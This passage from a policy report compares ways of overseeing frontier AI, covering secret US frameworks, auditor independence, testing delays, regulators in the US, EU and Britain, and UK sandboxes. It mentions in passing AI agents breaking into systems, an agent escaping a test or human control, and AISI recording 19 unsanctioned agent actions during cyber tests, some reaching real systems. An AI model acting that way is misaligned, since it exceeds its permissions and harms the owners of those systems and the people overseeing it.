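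Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to companies, but the White House had not published it by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the framework leaves out open-weight models and the threshold for coverage is secret. Because that threshold depends on hacking ability, the framework might also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

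Other decisions have made the process harder to check. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In September, the White House also wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

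The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that secret rules let a president reward friends and punish enemies, for example by giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. It wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

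The FRONTIER Act would provide much of that. Its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign intelligence services, so the bill might not have prevented the June letter.

### Finding auditors and paying them

ARI says there is currently no healthy market in verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would produce licensing rules, but it would not train people to test frontier models. If Congress made audits compulsory too quickly, developers might hire firms that could check little more than paperwork.

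The shortage is a better argument for government examiners than for giving up on audits. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each lab needed 30 full-time examiners, the team would have 150 people. Hiring them on civil service pay would be difficult, which is why both OpenAI and ARI want special hiring powers. Private verifiers will become more useful if the number of developers grows.

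Voluntary audits might give new firms some practice. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House they would accept independent audits and strengthen their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Auditors who depend on their clients for work are a harder problem. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic's draft would ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could still be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again next year.

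There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would be less effective for AI, because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than smoke, but assigning auditors and paying them centrally would work the same way.

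ARI's plan includes several of these protections. Developers' fees would go into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In the plan's final phase, the developer would choose one verifier in each field and the government would assign another, so officials could investigate if the two disagreed. The FRONTIER Act relies on licences, a ban on material misrepresentation and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on verifiers' independence. Adding a central fund to the bill would cost little.

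### The cost of delay

Developers worry that a government test will delay their products while competitors move ahead. If a model leads the market for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time. The government held GPT-5.6 for 12 days, much less than drug companies wait for approval, but OpenAI did not know in advance how long the hold would last.

Much of this delay is avoidable. Government testers can work alongside the developer's own, as outside evaluators already do, instead of waiting for the developer to finish. Staged access also helps. When the Commerce Department relaxed its hold on Mythos 5, Anthropic could supply the model to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, so those who most needed to find flaws in their systems got it early.

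A deadline for government testing is reasonable, but OpenAI's version puts all the risk of government delay on the public, because a model that hasn't been tested in time is released automatically. Without a deadline, delays would hurt the developer instead, and officials could block a model by doing nothing. A fair compromise would be a fixed testing period that the testers could extend once if they published their reasons.

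### Models that stay inside the company

A test before public release does not cover a model that the developer uses only in-house, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. The executive order's early access and OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation both depend on a planned release, so neither would have applied to that prototype. OpenAI also proposes that certified assessors periodically examine powerful internal models, but a company can start using a new model between assessments.

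ARI's plan counts internal use as deployment, so its standards and examinations would apply there too. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research, and report any major change within four business days. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt internal use in an emergency. The June export letter also applied inside Anthropic, but only to foreign staff, so American employees could have kept using a model that the government considered too dangerous for their foreign colleagues.

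Officials cannot stop internal use of a model if they do not know it exists. The law could require developers to notify the government when a large training run ends, and to let examiners test the model before staff or AI agents use it widely. Examiners would waste some time on models that developers later abandoned, but they would test the others before internal use had spread.

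## Existing agencies, safety institutes or a dedicated AI regulator

Where a government places its AI examiners affects whether they understand the reports they receive and whether a politician can tell them not to pursue one. In California, frontier developers' reports go to the state's disaster agency. The European Union has built a unit inside the European Commission. Britain has a testing institute with no legal powers, and MPs, peers and campaigners there want a new regulator.

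| Body | Powers over frontier developers | Staff and money | Who controls it | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports, while the Attorney General seeks fines | A small task within a large disaster agency | Governor | None |
| US Commerce Department | Export licences | Up to $10 million in 2024 for its testing institute | President | Voluntary, through CAISI |
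| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models, while the Commission can fine and order recalls | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | European Commission | Compulsory |
| Britain's AISI | None | About 100 staff | Ministers | Voluntary |
| New British regulator (proposed) | Access, release conditions, intervention | Undecided | Depends on the statute | Compulsory |

### Agencies that already exist

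An existing agency can start work at once. California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a round-the-clock warning centre, which suits reports of imminent danger to life. But its staff are experienced in emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires rather than AI. SB 53 gives them no access to models, so they can judge an incident only from what the developer or a member of the public tells them. The office answers to the governor, but the Attorney General, who would bring any case, is elected separately, so a governor who wanted to protect a local company could not simply order the case dropped.

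New York assigned oversight of frontier AI to its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience questioning reluctant banks and insurers but none testing frontier models.

The US Commerce Department both tests AI models and enforces export controls. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a non-regulatory standards agency, examines models under voluntary agreements and cannot order developers to do anything. The department's export control bureau has enforcement powers and shut off Anthropic's best models in June. The FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary for AI Security to the department.

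The department's weak point is its lack of independence. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, the department also promotes American exports, and officials paused CAISI's public reports by issuing an instruction. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that want access to a new model: governments, independent evaluators, and the cybersecurity researchers who use it to find flaws. The June executive order strengthened the government's claim to get access first, which it can use to delay access for others, as the White House tried to do with Britain's institute in September.

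Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A department would have more staff and status than an office inside the Department of Commerce, but it would not be more independent, because the president would choose its head and could also dismiss that person.

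### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest permanent powers of any body in the table, but it is part of the Commission's digital department rather than a separate agency, and the Commission decides whether to fine a company. Many of its staff work on research, AI adoption and other parts of the AI Act, so the team that reads frontier developers' reports is much smaller than the office's total staff.

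National ministers cannot give the Commission orders. However, the Commission also wants AI investment and negotiates trade with Washington, so a decision to recall an American model would always be partly political and economic. As part of the Commission, the AI Office can draw on decades of experience fighting large American technology companies in court, which a new agency would have to develop.

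Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told MPs in late 2023 that people in Brussels expected the EU's AI Office to need two to three years to become fully functional, while Britain's institute could already evaluate models, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The forecast was about right, as the Commission set up the office in early 2024 and gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026. Donelan called the office "their version of our AI Safety Institute", but it was always meant to regulate as well. Britain could move in months because a research team needs no legal powers, while the EU had to pass a law and give companies time to prepare for it.

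### What AISI gets by consent

The government has moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, although AISI's website still describes it as "a research organisation within" the science department. No statute protects AISI, so ministers can change its role without Parliament's approval. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

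AISI's record is good. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, they found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says all were fixed before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told MPs AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with every frontier company before deployment.

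That is better access than many regulators get, though AISI has not always had it. In a 2024 report covered by Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the Commons science committee raised claims that some developers had not let the institute test their models.

The successes are also little guide to the hardest case. Blocking a trick that gets past a model's safeguards costs little compared with the income from the model, so a company has every reason to do it. Nobody outside government knows what would happen if AISI found a danger that the developer could remove only by holding back its best product for six months. AISI could advise the company to wait, and could warn ministers. Its directors warned the Prime Minister on 29 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026,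 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He published the letter, but he has no more power than AISI to hold back a model on safety grounds.

AISI is also less accountable than a regulator would have to be. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. Such delays are a minor annoyance in a research body but would be a serious fault in a regulator that could take products off the market.

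### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest British case for new powers is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. At its first hearing in October, it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials.

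Much of the committee's argument is economic. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust the technology enough to use it. Recent break-ins by AI agents have damaged that trust. AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, which "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company thinks its model is safe and the government's testers disagree. The last point is the strongest, because such a disagreement is when a developer would stop cooperating.

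The committee lists ten gaps, which different institutions would have to fill. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk it will tolerate. The committee wants government to decide both and answer to Parliament for its decisions. That seems right, because testing cannot determine how much danger a country should accept in exchange for better medicines.

Four gaps concern evidence. The state has no legal right of access to models, no independent body has to verify developers' safety claims, and developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before release or report incidents. The government's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly close the incident-reporting gap. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) gives a recent example of the verification gap. He told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's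 evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An institute with a legal right to see models and documents could fill most of these gaps without becoming a regulator.

Another three of the committee's proposals require someone with the power to give orders: controls on training, containment and internal use; a power to restrict or halt deployment; and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Those safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which Chinese developers are producing in growing numbers. An official would have to intervene before a model was published, and a British official could rarely do so with a company in China.

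The remaining gaps are weak liability and redress, and poor protection for whistleblowers. Closing them requires new law that courts can apply. A regulator could receive reports from whistleblowers, but victims would still need a statute setting out who must compensate them.

The committee also sets out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. It says that each has limitations on its own. Targeted laws miss dangers that nobody has predicted. Digital rights help someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job, but not the victims of a pandemic. Criminal penalties deter people but don't stop an AI agent that escapes human control by itself. A convention would achieve little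 unless the United States and China signed it.

The duty to prevent harm covers new dangers best, but it also depends most on having a regulator, because someone has to specify what the duty requires. British workplace law has worked this way since 1974. Employers must protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, the Health and Safety Executive publishes guidance on what that involves, and its inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately. An employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the work normally cannot resume during the appeal.

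By the committee's own reasoning, AISI would be a poor place for such inspectors. The committee's report says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the country must protect voluntary cooperation and access to talent. Giving AISI the power to punish would put that cooperation at risk, so the new powers fit better in a separate body.

### Two jobs called "AI regulator"

People who ask for an AI regulator often want quite different organisations, either one that oversees AI throughout the economy or one that deals only with frontier developers.

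Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has promoted the first idea since 2023. His AI Regulation Bill would make ministers create an AI Authority with a mainly coordinating role. It would check that existing regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between their remits and accredit independent auditors. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) argues that the country can no longer accept a "wait and see, voluntary, partial domain-specific approach". A speaker in a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026) gave the example of young job applicants whom software rejects without their knowledge, and who would have little redress even if they knew.

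The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in September. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for discipline and scan faces in public. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

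The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, wants something closer to a frontier regulator, which could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further by proposing licences, a power to shut down models and a scientific advisory group to keep the board informed. Australia's government proposed an AI safety regulator in November after the Medicare breach, iTnews reported.

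Opponents say that a new body would duplicate existing work. This is a good objection to the first kind of regulator. The firm with the medical scanner already deals with two regulators, and adding a third for the same software may only slow things down. In June, one parliamentarian quoted by Parallel Parliament rejected a single AI regulator for a similar reason, preferring that existing regulators adopt common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth. A coordinating authority like Holmes's would overlap less than Sobel's, since it would mostly supervise other regulators.

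The objection is much weaker against a frontier regulator, because no sector regulator is responsible for what happens inside a developer's laboratory. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in April that government should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a thief can steal a model's weights, or an agent can escape from a test, before the model has any ordinary users. Some cases would be shared, such as a chatbot that harms a child, where Ofcom, the communications regulator, also has duties. Narayan has told MPs that AISI already passes what it learns to Ofcom, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and a frontier regulator could do the same.

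A single point of contact is a smaller advantage of a dedicated AI regulator than supporters suggest. A developer whose agent broke into a British hospital would find it easier to call one number than four, but the government could provide that number right away by having one office take the report and forward it. Expertise is a better argument. Someone who examines frontier models every week will spot a weak test that a general regulator would miss, and since few such people exist, it makes sense to put them together. A clear duty helps too, because an agency that also handles floods or exports will put AI aside when those become urgent.

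### Candour and the power to punish

A developer that works with AISI voluntarily can offer far more than a law would require. It might give testers a version of the model without safeguards, let them talk to its engineers, and tell them which weakness worries it most. If the same testers could recommend a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message. AISI would still get access to the model, but it might have to find that weakness without the developer's help.

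Suppose developers tell a friendly tester about 20 weaknesses and fix 18 of them. They tell a tester with the power to punish them about only 12, but that tester makes them fix all 12. The friendly tester gets more weaknesses fixed, but that comparison is misleading if the two it could not get fixed justified cancelling the release.

Aviation offers some evidence that people are afraid to report safety problems to a body that can punish them. When the American aviation regulator began a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, it soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because people were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. Many countries also keep accident investigators separate from the regulator so that witnesses can speak freely.

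Experience in banking suggests the opposite. Supervisors can fine a bank or restrict its business, yet banks tell them a great deal in private, partly because hiding a problem is itself an offence and partly because they will need the supervisor's goodwill in future. A regulator with the power to punish companies can still get candid reports from them if it punishes concealment much more severely than honest mistakes. However, AI companies lack the generations of experience that have taught banks how supervisors respond when they admit a problem.

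There is no clear evidence yet from frontier AI. The Commerce Department approved Fable and then shut it off, but no one has shown whether developers now tell CAISI less.

The best arrangement seems to be to keep AISI and the regulator separate and limit what they share. AISI would continue testing by consent, and the regulator could not fine a company based on what it volunteered to AISI. The regulator would have its own right to demand documents and access. AISI would have to alert the regulator only when a model posed an imminent and severe danger or a developer refused to fix a serious fault. This would make companies a little more guarded about their worst problems, but advice alone may not solve those problems, and a duty to report incidents would make it risky for companies to keep quiet about them.

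The tester and the regulator should also be kept apart so that AISI does not investigate harm caused by its own tests. Over four days in July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, some of which reached real systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI found no resulting harm, but a future test could cause some.

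### Capture, delay and a small market

A regulator that deals with only five companies can easily adopt their views, a problem known as regulatory capture. The companies employ most of the experts it needs and can offer its staff much better pay when they leave. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned about capture and called for stronger governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department.

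Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic has since illustrated the risk. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role there while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In a September letter for the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Neither ARIA nor AISI is a regulator, so the problem can arise without a new regulator. A statute could at least require a gap before officials join a company they have supervised, and require the regulator to publish its reasons when it approves a model.

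Charging developers fees would protect a dedicated AI regulator from a minister who wanted to underfund it. If 150 staff cost £150,000 each, the annual bill would be £22.5 million, or £4.5 million from each of five developers, which is trivial for large AI companies. Finding 150 suitable people would be far harder than raising the money, and hiring them from AISI would damage the institute. Seconding staff between the two bodies would help, with a rule that nobody may fine a company they have just tested with its consent.

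Setting up a regulator would take years if Parliament waited for a complete design, but using an existing one can also be slow. Ofcom had been running for two decades when it got its online safety powers in October 2023, yet it could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025 because it had to consult on the detailed rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a frontier regulator "may eventually be needed" but notes a debate over whether to create it soon or wait until safety standards mature. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how to reduce them.

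That uncertainty is a reason to delay detailed standards, but not a good reason to delay a right to inspect, because inspections would help reduce it.

Britain's hardest problem is that it has little leverage over companies. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so the regulator's main sanction would be to keep a model off the British market, which would also deprive British users of it. A company might decide the market was not worth the trouble, and AISI could lose early access to the model as well. The EU can take that risk more easily because its market is several times larger.

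The companies may be less hostile than this implies. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that some people in the leading labs had said intervention was needed. He wants independent experts to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the labs. But a developer's consent would not be enough if Washington objected. After the June export controls cut off users in allied countries until 1 July, researchers at the University of Surrey concluded that governments should negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. By the same reasoning, a British regulator would gain more from an agreement with the United States that British testers may see new models before release than from a larger maximum fine.

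## Regulatory innovation offices and sandboxes

Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office finds out why new products are delayed at regulators and helps to resolve the delays. It cannot fine companies, demand documents or block releases, and regulators still decide the cases. The Labour government set it up within the science department, DSIT, in October 2024, after a manifesto pledge. It began with four sectors: space, AI in healthcare, drones and other autonomous technology, and engineering biology, which includes meat grown from cells. Lord Willetts, a former Conservative science minister, has chaired it since March 2025. He works with ministers on its direction and hears from companies directly.

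### From complaint to rule change

A case often starts when a company cannot get an answer from a regulator. In January 2026 the Regulatory Innovation Office opened a trial "Front Door", a form on which robotics and defence firms could report barriers, according to techUK's *Regulatory Innovation Office announces two new priority areas and Front Door pilot* (2026). A second round, open to every business, ran until 19 June. It asked each firm to name its product and the regulator it was having trouble with (Wired-Gov, 2026).

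Staff then look for the exact obstacle, which may not be the law. *Regulation and innovation* (Willetts, 2026) gives the example of drone noise. The Civil Aviation Authority's rules mention noise, but the authority judges how much weight to give each complaint. Complaints could endanger a trial of drones doing life-saving work, even where the drones replaced loud motorcycles. The authority can fix that by changing its practice. Delivery robots pose a harder problem, because the Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from the pavement and no court has decided whether a robot is one. The office can only take that problem to ministers.

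The Regulatory Innovation Office can bring a regulator together with the government department responsible for it, advise on changes to the law, and pay for trials or skills. It has no "superior legal powers over regulation", according to techUK's *What is the Regulatory Innovation Office and what is it not*.

The Regulatory Innovation Office's first annual report (2025) lists two funds. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund awarded about £8.9 million in October 2025 to regulators and local councils for experiments, such as drone services in rural Scotland. The AI Capability Fund provided up to £3.6 million for regulators' own use of AI. One grant of £800,000 went to the forum of four regulators that ran the AI and Digital Hub, for a single online library of digital rules. The sums are small, but a regulator with a tight budget may have no other money for experiments.

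### When note-taking software becomes a medical device

A GP might want software that listens to a consultation and drafts the letter to the hospital. If the software only transcribes, it is much like a dictation machine, but if it suggests a diagnosis, it is a medical device and its maker must satisfy the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Many products fall between these two cases.

In June 2025, NHS England told the health service that software that only summarised a conversation was a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. Willetts says this was not quite the MHRA's approach. A company could therefore get different answers from two public bodies about whether its product needed regulating.

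The office responded by supporting a second year of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under relaxed or specially interpreted rules. The Airlock's second phase includes AI assistants for clinicians and is meant to establish when a feature counts as diagnosis rather than paperwork. The MHRA also made note-taking software one of the first topics for its new commission on AI in healthcare, whose chair sits on the office's expert council. By July 2026 the Airlock had multi-year funding, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026).

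This is a sensible use of such an office, because the company needed someone to notice that two public bodies disagreed, and neither body had much reason to check. But the MHRA still has to decide where the boundary lies, and the office cannot make it do so by a particular date.

### A new home and a new neighbour

Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the Regulatory Innovation Office. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over DSIT's science and innovation work, so that department is the office's most likely home. The government does not appear to have confirmed this.

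Such a move would fix an awkward split in responsibilities. Under the founding statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Regulatory Innovation Office* (2024), the business department kept oversight of regulators' performance, so the office had to persuade regulators that answered to someone else. When an MP asked Willetts what levers he had, he replied that the business department led on regulatory policy, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

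In the October Budget, Chancellor John Healey restored the Better Regulation Executive, which is more powerful than the innovation office. This joint unit of the Treasury and the Prime Minister's office is meant to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, worth £5.6 billion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). The executive looks for needless paperwork across the whole economy, while the innovation office works on particular technologies.

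*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposes giving the office's work a firmer legal basis through a statutory UK Innovation Office, which would cover every sector, oversee sandboxes and ensure that successful trials led to new rules. This would address a common problem, since successful pilots often end without changing the rules. But the new office would have an interest in declaring its own trials a success, so someone else should evaluate them.

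### What the first year achieved

The office's first-year report mixes things that had happened with things it hoped would happen.

| Claim | Status in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Approval times for complex drone operations cut by more than 60% | Reported as achieved |
| Blood samples flown between two London hospitals in under 2 minutes, compared with 30 by road | Achieved on one route |
| Seven precision-fermentation food firms moved to the next stage of approval within six months | Achieved, but short of final approval |
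| Approval times for some novel foods cut by 50% | Expected |
| Safety assessments of the first two cell-grown foods | Due by February 2027 |
| Drones and other new aircraft adding up to £103 billion to the economy by 2050 | Projection |

The faster drone approvals are the best result, though the Regulatory Innovation Office does not say how many days approval took before or after the change. A fall from 100 days to 40 would matter more to a start-up than one from ten days to four. The Civil Aviation Authority cut the time by adopting a standard risk assessment developed by an international group of aviation authorities, and it might well have adopted it without the office. The two-minute flight is impressive, but it reflects the drone's speed rather than the speed of approval.

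The 50% cut for novel foods was a forecast about products that had not yet been through the process. The office had put £3 million into the Food Standards Agency's skills and support for applicants, which could plausibly save time. The first decisions on cell-grown products will make it clearer whether it did.

GEN's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)* rightly calls the report a self-assessment of activity. An independent evaluation could compare approval times in the sectors the office chose with those in similar sectors where it did not work.

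### How far a sandbox can bend the rules

The government wants to go beyond advice with its planned Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers temporarily change or suspend a law for companies in an approved trial, and make the change permanent if the trial went well. One planned use is the AI Growth Lab, which would bring several regulators together to supervise AI products that fall under more than one regulator's remit.

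The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out the steps for creating and running a sandbox. Officials identify a legal barrier, the government legislates for a sandbox, and companies apply to join. They agree the scope and safeguards, then test the product on the live market while officials monitor it and collect evidence. Officials can pause or stop a test if risks emerge.

Suppose the company with the AI tool that reads medical scans wanted to improve its software every month, but a rule required fresh approval for each change. The company could learn in the Airlock how the MHRA interprets the rule, while in the Growth Lab ministers might suspend the rule for a year on condition that a doctor checked every scan. If the monthly updates caused no extra errors, ministers could then change the rule for everyone.

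This would still take time, because each sandbox needs legislation before anyone can apply. The powers don't exist yet. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, but the bill was still a proposal in late November.

The EU's AI Act is more cautious. It requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026, though lawmakers have since extended the deadline. National authorities guide companies through the Act's requirements instead of waiving them. Authorities cannot fine a company under the Act for breaches during the trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any damage it causes. In September the Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation on national sandboxes in general,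 which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees as a quiet attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up.

American proposals are closer to plain waivers. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, as introduced in 2025, would let companies ask for relief from federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* argues that this would open the way to deregulation far beyond AI. The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, has a disputed section on "AI Innovation Labs". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) describes a joint letter against the section. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that labour and consumer groups are among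 the opponents.

Utah's Office of AI Policy already lets companies test products under oversight designed for each case, while officials study where the state might need more regulation (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). Britain's guidance is almost entirely about obstructive rules, but a trial can just as easily reveal that a rule is missing, and the Growth Lab should have to report that too.

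| Scheme | Effect on the rules | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, UK | Clarifies them | Medicines regulator | Running |
| AI Growth Lab, UK | Could change or suspend them for a trial | Several regulators together | Needs new law |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Leaves them in place, with protection from fines | National authorities | Required by law |
| SANDBOX Act, US | Could waive or change federal rules | Federal agencies and the White House science office | Bill |
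| Utah | Tailors oversight to each company | State Office of AI Policy | Running |

### Do sandboxes work?

The best evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016 and admitted them in batches. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used the staggered entry dates to compare firms that had joined with firms that had not. Joining made firms 50% more likely to raise capital and increased the amount they raised by 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

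The regulator picks promising firms that might have done well anyway. Because firms joined on staggered dates, early entrants can be compared with later ones, which the regulator also picked. This is fairer than comparing them with firms that never got in, but firms may still have applied just as their prospects were improving.

The results are encouraging for start-ups and plausible, since investors will pay less for a company when they cannot judge its legal risk. But the study did not measure whether customers were better off, and a sandbox could help firms raise money for products that turn out to be poor value or unsafe. Medical AI might also differ from a payments app, because a missed cancer cannot be undone the way a lost payment can be refunded.

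Patients in a live trial bear some of the risk, although they did not apply to join. The British guidance promises clear responsibilities and protections "upfront" but does not specify who would compensate someone harmed while a rule was suspended. The bill could keep the company liable, as the EU does.

### No queue for frontier developers

A regulatory innovation office has little to offer a frontier developer. Britain has no approval process for frontier models, so the office has no approvals to speed up, and a company like OpenAI could decline to answer its questions.

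Sandboxes have the same limit, because a company accepts supervision in exchange for relief from a rule, and a developer that faces no such rule has nothing to gain. The Growth Lab might still produce useful evidence about frontier models, because many of the products in it would run on them. If a hospital's AI assistant started inventing drug doses, its maker would have to deal with officials straight away, but would know only how its own product had failed. The developer of the underlying model would hold that model's test results, and the published plans would not oblige it to share them.

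If Parliament passes duties for frontier developers, it should probably exempt those duties from the sandbox powers. Officials can end a trial of delivery robots by taking the robots off the street, but they can't reverse a trial of weaker security once someone has copied a model's weights.

### Growth and the regulator's judgment

An office that measures success by speed could push regulators to approve things they should refuse. The office says it preserves "the independence of regulatory decision-making", and it has no legal power to overrule regulators. Much of its work also does not lower standards. During the pandemic, the MHRA let companies apply on the same forms they used in the United States, which saved time without making any medicine less safe.

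Influence can work without legal power, however. In April 2025 two ministers wrote to the Civil Aviation Authority about priorities for drones, and the office lists the letter among its examples of strategic support. The office also presents the London blood-sample flights as an example to other regulators. The authority gave particular weight to the benefit to the NHS when it approved and then extended the flights, and it accepted the risk of noise complaints and appeals. That decision seems fair, and how much noise a city should tolerate is partly a political question. A ministerial letter about how close drones may fly to airliners would be much more troubling.

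The office's performance measures deserve more scrutiny than its letters, because a regulator could improve all of them by being less strict. The office has agreed with the Food Standards Agency to track how long companies take to pass each stage of approval, how many pass each stage, and what businesses think of the process. It could balance these measures by counting a quick, well-reasoned refusal as a success, in line with Willetts's own remark that there is "nothing worse than a slow no". It could also track products that later need a recall.

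He also accepts that established companies could capture regulatory policy, but argues that new technologies tend to disrupt those companies. This only partly answers the objection, because start-ups and their investors lobby too. The first-year report quotes companies, trade associations and regulators at length, but no patient or consumer groups. The office could correct this cheaply by giving such groups their own way to raise problems.

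The bill will put stronger pressure on regulators to support growth. In October 2025 the government announced a tougher duty on regulators to help businesses grow and a public dashboard of regulators' performance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth alongside accountability measures* (2025). The bill would also let ministers define what growth means for different regulators. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* lists the Health and Safety Executive among the bodies affected. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government as saying that regulators must still put their core duties first and will keep their operational independence.

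That assurance would be stronger as a clause in the bill saying that safety prevails when the two duties conflict. Without it, an inspector who wanted to stop dangerous work would have to consider how the decision would look on the dashboard. The wording could also matter for frontier AI. If Parliament asked an existing regulator to oversee developers, the regulator's growth duty might apply to its supervision of some of the most valuable companies in the world.

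## AI ministers, advisers and chief AI officers

AI ministers, advisers and chief AI officers differ in the money, laws and staff they control. Some governments also have a central taskforce that works alongside the head of government.

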